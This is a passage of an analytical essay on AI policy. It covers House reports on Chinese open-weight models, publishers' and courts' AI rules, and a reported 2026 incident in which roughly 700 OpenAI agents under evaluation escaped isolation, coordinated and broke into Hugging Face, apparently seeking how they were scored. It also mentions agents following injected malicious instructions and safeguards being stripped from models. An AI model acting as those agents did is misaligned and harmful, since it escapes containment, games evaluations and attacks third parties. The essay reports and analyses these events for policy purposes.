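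Earlier statements from the committees distinguished less clearly between models and services. In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) listed "low-cost, open-weight, and API-accessible systems" together. An API is a connection through which one company's software sends requests to another's, so this list combined models that can run entirely on a customer's computers with services that receive the customer's text. A 2025 report by the China committee had concentrated on services. It described DeepSeek's website and app as a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop.

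The November report draws better distinctions. One of its five findings concerns China's strategy of making other countries dependent on its models, and another concerns behaviour and security problems that ordinary evaluations may miss. The companies it examined show why these distinctions matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer. Bresnick (2026) describes the wider pattern in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

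Blocking connections to Chinese servers would therefore do little to address the risks of the Chinese models Airbnb uses. Hosting them in the United States protects guests' messages from the developer, but any hidden behaviour in the weights would remain. An official who thinks of Chinese AI as an app that sends data to China might regard domestic hosting as a complete solution. Officials might also focus so much on hidden behaviour that they forget employees can still open the app on their phones.

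Hidden behaviour also differs from ordinary weakness. The US standards agency NIST found in 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. An attacker can use that flaw even if nobody planted it. Limiting what an agent can do helps against both planted behaviour and ordinary weaknesses, whereas a search for secret triggers would address only planted behaviour.

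The comparison with Huawei works best for dependence. In both cases, a cheap product that solves a real problem can spread before anyone has considered how to replace it. The chairmen acknowledge that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower because it can be adapted, renamed and built into other products. But the risk is smaller in one way, since a company can keep using weights it has already downloaded and the developer can't recall them. The stricter licences and possible limits on overseas access that the chairmen describe would mainly affect later versions.

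The likely time and expense of replacement also differ. The chairmen write that removing the earlier technology took years and billions of dollars, but that replacing products derived from an AI model "can take months of work". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes them as warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. A reader of the news story would expect replacement to be as slow and expensive as removing Huawei's technology, although a company whose software can switch between models may need to do little more than test the new one.

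Other metaphors draw attention to different risks. The title of the press release for the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted", which suggests dependence. Raleigh (2026), in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, uses the image of soldiers hidden inside a gift, but applies it to global dependency, censorship and political leverage. Dependency could harm a company even if the model contained nothing hidden.

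The chairmen also describe a fourth risk, which doesn't require any American company to use a Chinese model. They cite an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and they note that someone could strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cite reports that an attacker breached several South Korean banks with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The four risks call for different protections:

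| Risk | Where it arises | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer receives private text | In the developer's own app or online service | Blocking the service, or running the model elsewhere | Testing the weights |
| The weights produce harmful behaviour | Wherever the model runs, including renamed copies | Testing, records of a model's origin, fewer privileges | Hosting the model at home |
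| A company depends on one supplier | In products built around one family of models | Software that can switch models, competitive alternatives | Blocking foreign servers |
| Attackers use the model | Anywhere, whatever the victim uses | Faster repairs, shared warnings about threats | Barring companies from using the model |

The chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American alternatives. If tests can't rule out hidden behaviour, it may be reasonable to ban a model from a power station, though the same ban would be excessive for a program that sorts restaurant menus. But the ban can't protect the power station from an attacker who downloads the model. The report's recommendations to share threat information and strengthen defences are better suited to that.

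Beliefs about how the models fail may not have determined these recommendations. A politician who wants American companies to compete with China has reason to support American models even if Chinese ones are perfectly safe. The committees also set out to examine whether American companies had to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones, which is a question about industrial policy. We would know more about the chairmen's beliefs if they had rejected a narrower safeguard, such as limits on privileges, and explained why on the record.

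### Publishers' rules for authors

Scientific publishers also write rules about AI, on a smaller scale, and their wording is public. Lin examined policies from SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA) as they stood on 1 April 2026, and matched individual sentences to misconceptions in the taxonomy described earlier. The policies show signs of five of the six misconceptions. They don't show the belief that safety training is a removable filter, because they barely discuss how developers train models.

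Some of the matches are more convincing than others. The APS policy warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this treats a model as only a text generator and overlooks products that search for sources and check their answers. But the policy's claim that models can produce such content is true, and it gives authors a good reason to check what a model writes. A more accurate sentence would probably lead to the same rule.

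The warnings about outdated training data are more likely to mislead. SAGE and APS both tell authors that a model trained only up to a certain date may have incomplete knowledge, but neither accounts for products that search the web. Lin suggests asking whether the particular product relies on what it learned in training or retrieves current material, and how anyone has verified its main claims.

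SAGE and APS also warn that a model may reproduce substantial passages from other sources. This happens, but Lin argues that the warning draws attention away from more common problems, such as uncredited paraphrases and borrowed arguments. Software that searches for matching text can help catch copied passages, but it would miss an argument that the model has reworded, so the author has to look for earlier work that makes the same point.

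A more accurate belief would most clearly change the rules on confidentiality. The APA policy states that the organisation running an AI system "will likely have access" to whatever people enter. That is a sensible assumption about a public chatbot, but a peer reviewer could run an open-weight model on a computer with no internet connection, and the developer would then receive nothing. A rule about "generative AI" treats the two cases alike. Lin wants publishers to ask where a product stores the data, who can see it, how long it is kept and whether anyone may use it for training. Answering those questions is harder than following a simple ban, and an editor might reasonably prefer a rule that a busy reviewer can't misapply.

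SAGE and APS claim that AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin regards this as a strong theory of the mind that has no place in an editorial policy. The claim is also a poor reason for keeping people responsible for papers, because a rule based on it loses its justification whenever a model performs well on a test of critical thinking. Editors can instead hold authors responsible because someone has to answer for a paper's claims, however capable the software was.

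None of this shows that a misconception produced a rule. The policies include a justification, but an editor who understood the technology could have approved the same sentence because it was short. Lin agrees with much of what the publishers require, including disclosure, checking citations and protecting confidential material.

The policies may also have had little effect. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70% of journals had adopted an AI policy, usually a requirement to disclose its use. Authors rarely disclosed it, and AI-assisted writing kept increasing, with no detectable difference in its rate between journals with and without policies. The lack of disclosure is a fair criticism of disclosure rules. The rate of AI-assisted writing is a less useful measure of whether the policies prevented harm, because most of them didn't forbid it. A better study would compare how many false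 citations appeared in journals with and without policies.

Courts have written similar rules since a brief in Mata's lawsuit cited invented cases. Lin notes that some judges' orders regulate any use of AI rather than the risk of fabricated sources. Under such an order, a lawyer who used AI to correct grammar would have to disclose it. Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief without knowing that his colleague had used ChatGPT, would have had nothing to disclose. An order requiring whoever signs a brief to confirm that they have read every case in it would have covered him without depending on any theory of how ChatGPT works.

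Lin cites NIST's Generative AI Profile as an example of better drafting. The profile distinguishes between a model as first trained, an adapted model and the product people use, and calls for developers to document their changes at each stage. A publisher or a court could adopt the same distinctions without having to explain the technology to every author or lawyer.

### Describing the break-in at Hugging Face

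In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

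How people describe an event tends to affect which remedies they look for. Some news coverage of OpenAI's agents has used the word "rogue", including a Fortune headline in October about later incidents. The word suggests an individual that has turned against its owner, so people naturally try to find the disobedient agent and shut it down or train it to obey. But when some 700 agents behave the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they shared, such as their training or the design of the test, and removing individual agents would leave that cause in place.

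OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The phrase encourages people to prepare for something worse, which may well be wise, but it doesn't identify what needs to change. It also makes the event sound like a near miss, although the agents did break into another company's systems.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result. On this view, the agents' motives hardly matter, because a developer that tests agents on hacking should expect some of them to attack things outside the test and should contain them well enough to prevent this. The remedy would be stronger isolation, with legal liability to make companies pay for it. A court hasn't yet decided whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack.

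METR's finding adds a cause that isolation alone doesn't address. If agents have learned that knowing how they will be scored helps them succeed, they have a reason to look for that information wherever they are. Guarding the answers more closely would do little, because most of the agents apparently weren't looking for them. Developers would also have to change what training rewards and check whether agents still look for the scoring rules. Telling agents the rules might remove their reason to search, but would also make it easier to aim at the score instead of the task.

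The word "seemed" matters because an investigator has to infer why the agents acted as they did from their actions and writing, and a model's written reasoning can leave things out. An experiment could test the explanation by running similar agents in a secure copy of the evaluation and telling half of them how they would be scored. Researchers could then compare how often each group tried to get out. Until then, the case for isolation is stronger than the case for any particular change to training, since isolation is useful whatever caused the behavior. But OpenAI had supposedly isolated these agents too, so a regulator who requires isolation also needs evidence that it works.

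The attacker's motive also matters to possible victims. None of the hackers that Wash's interviewees described would break into one company to find out how another company was marking a test. A business that judges its risk by asking who would want its data could conclude that it has nothing worth stealing, and still be attacked by an agent for reasons unrelated to its data.
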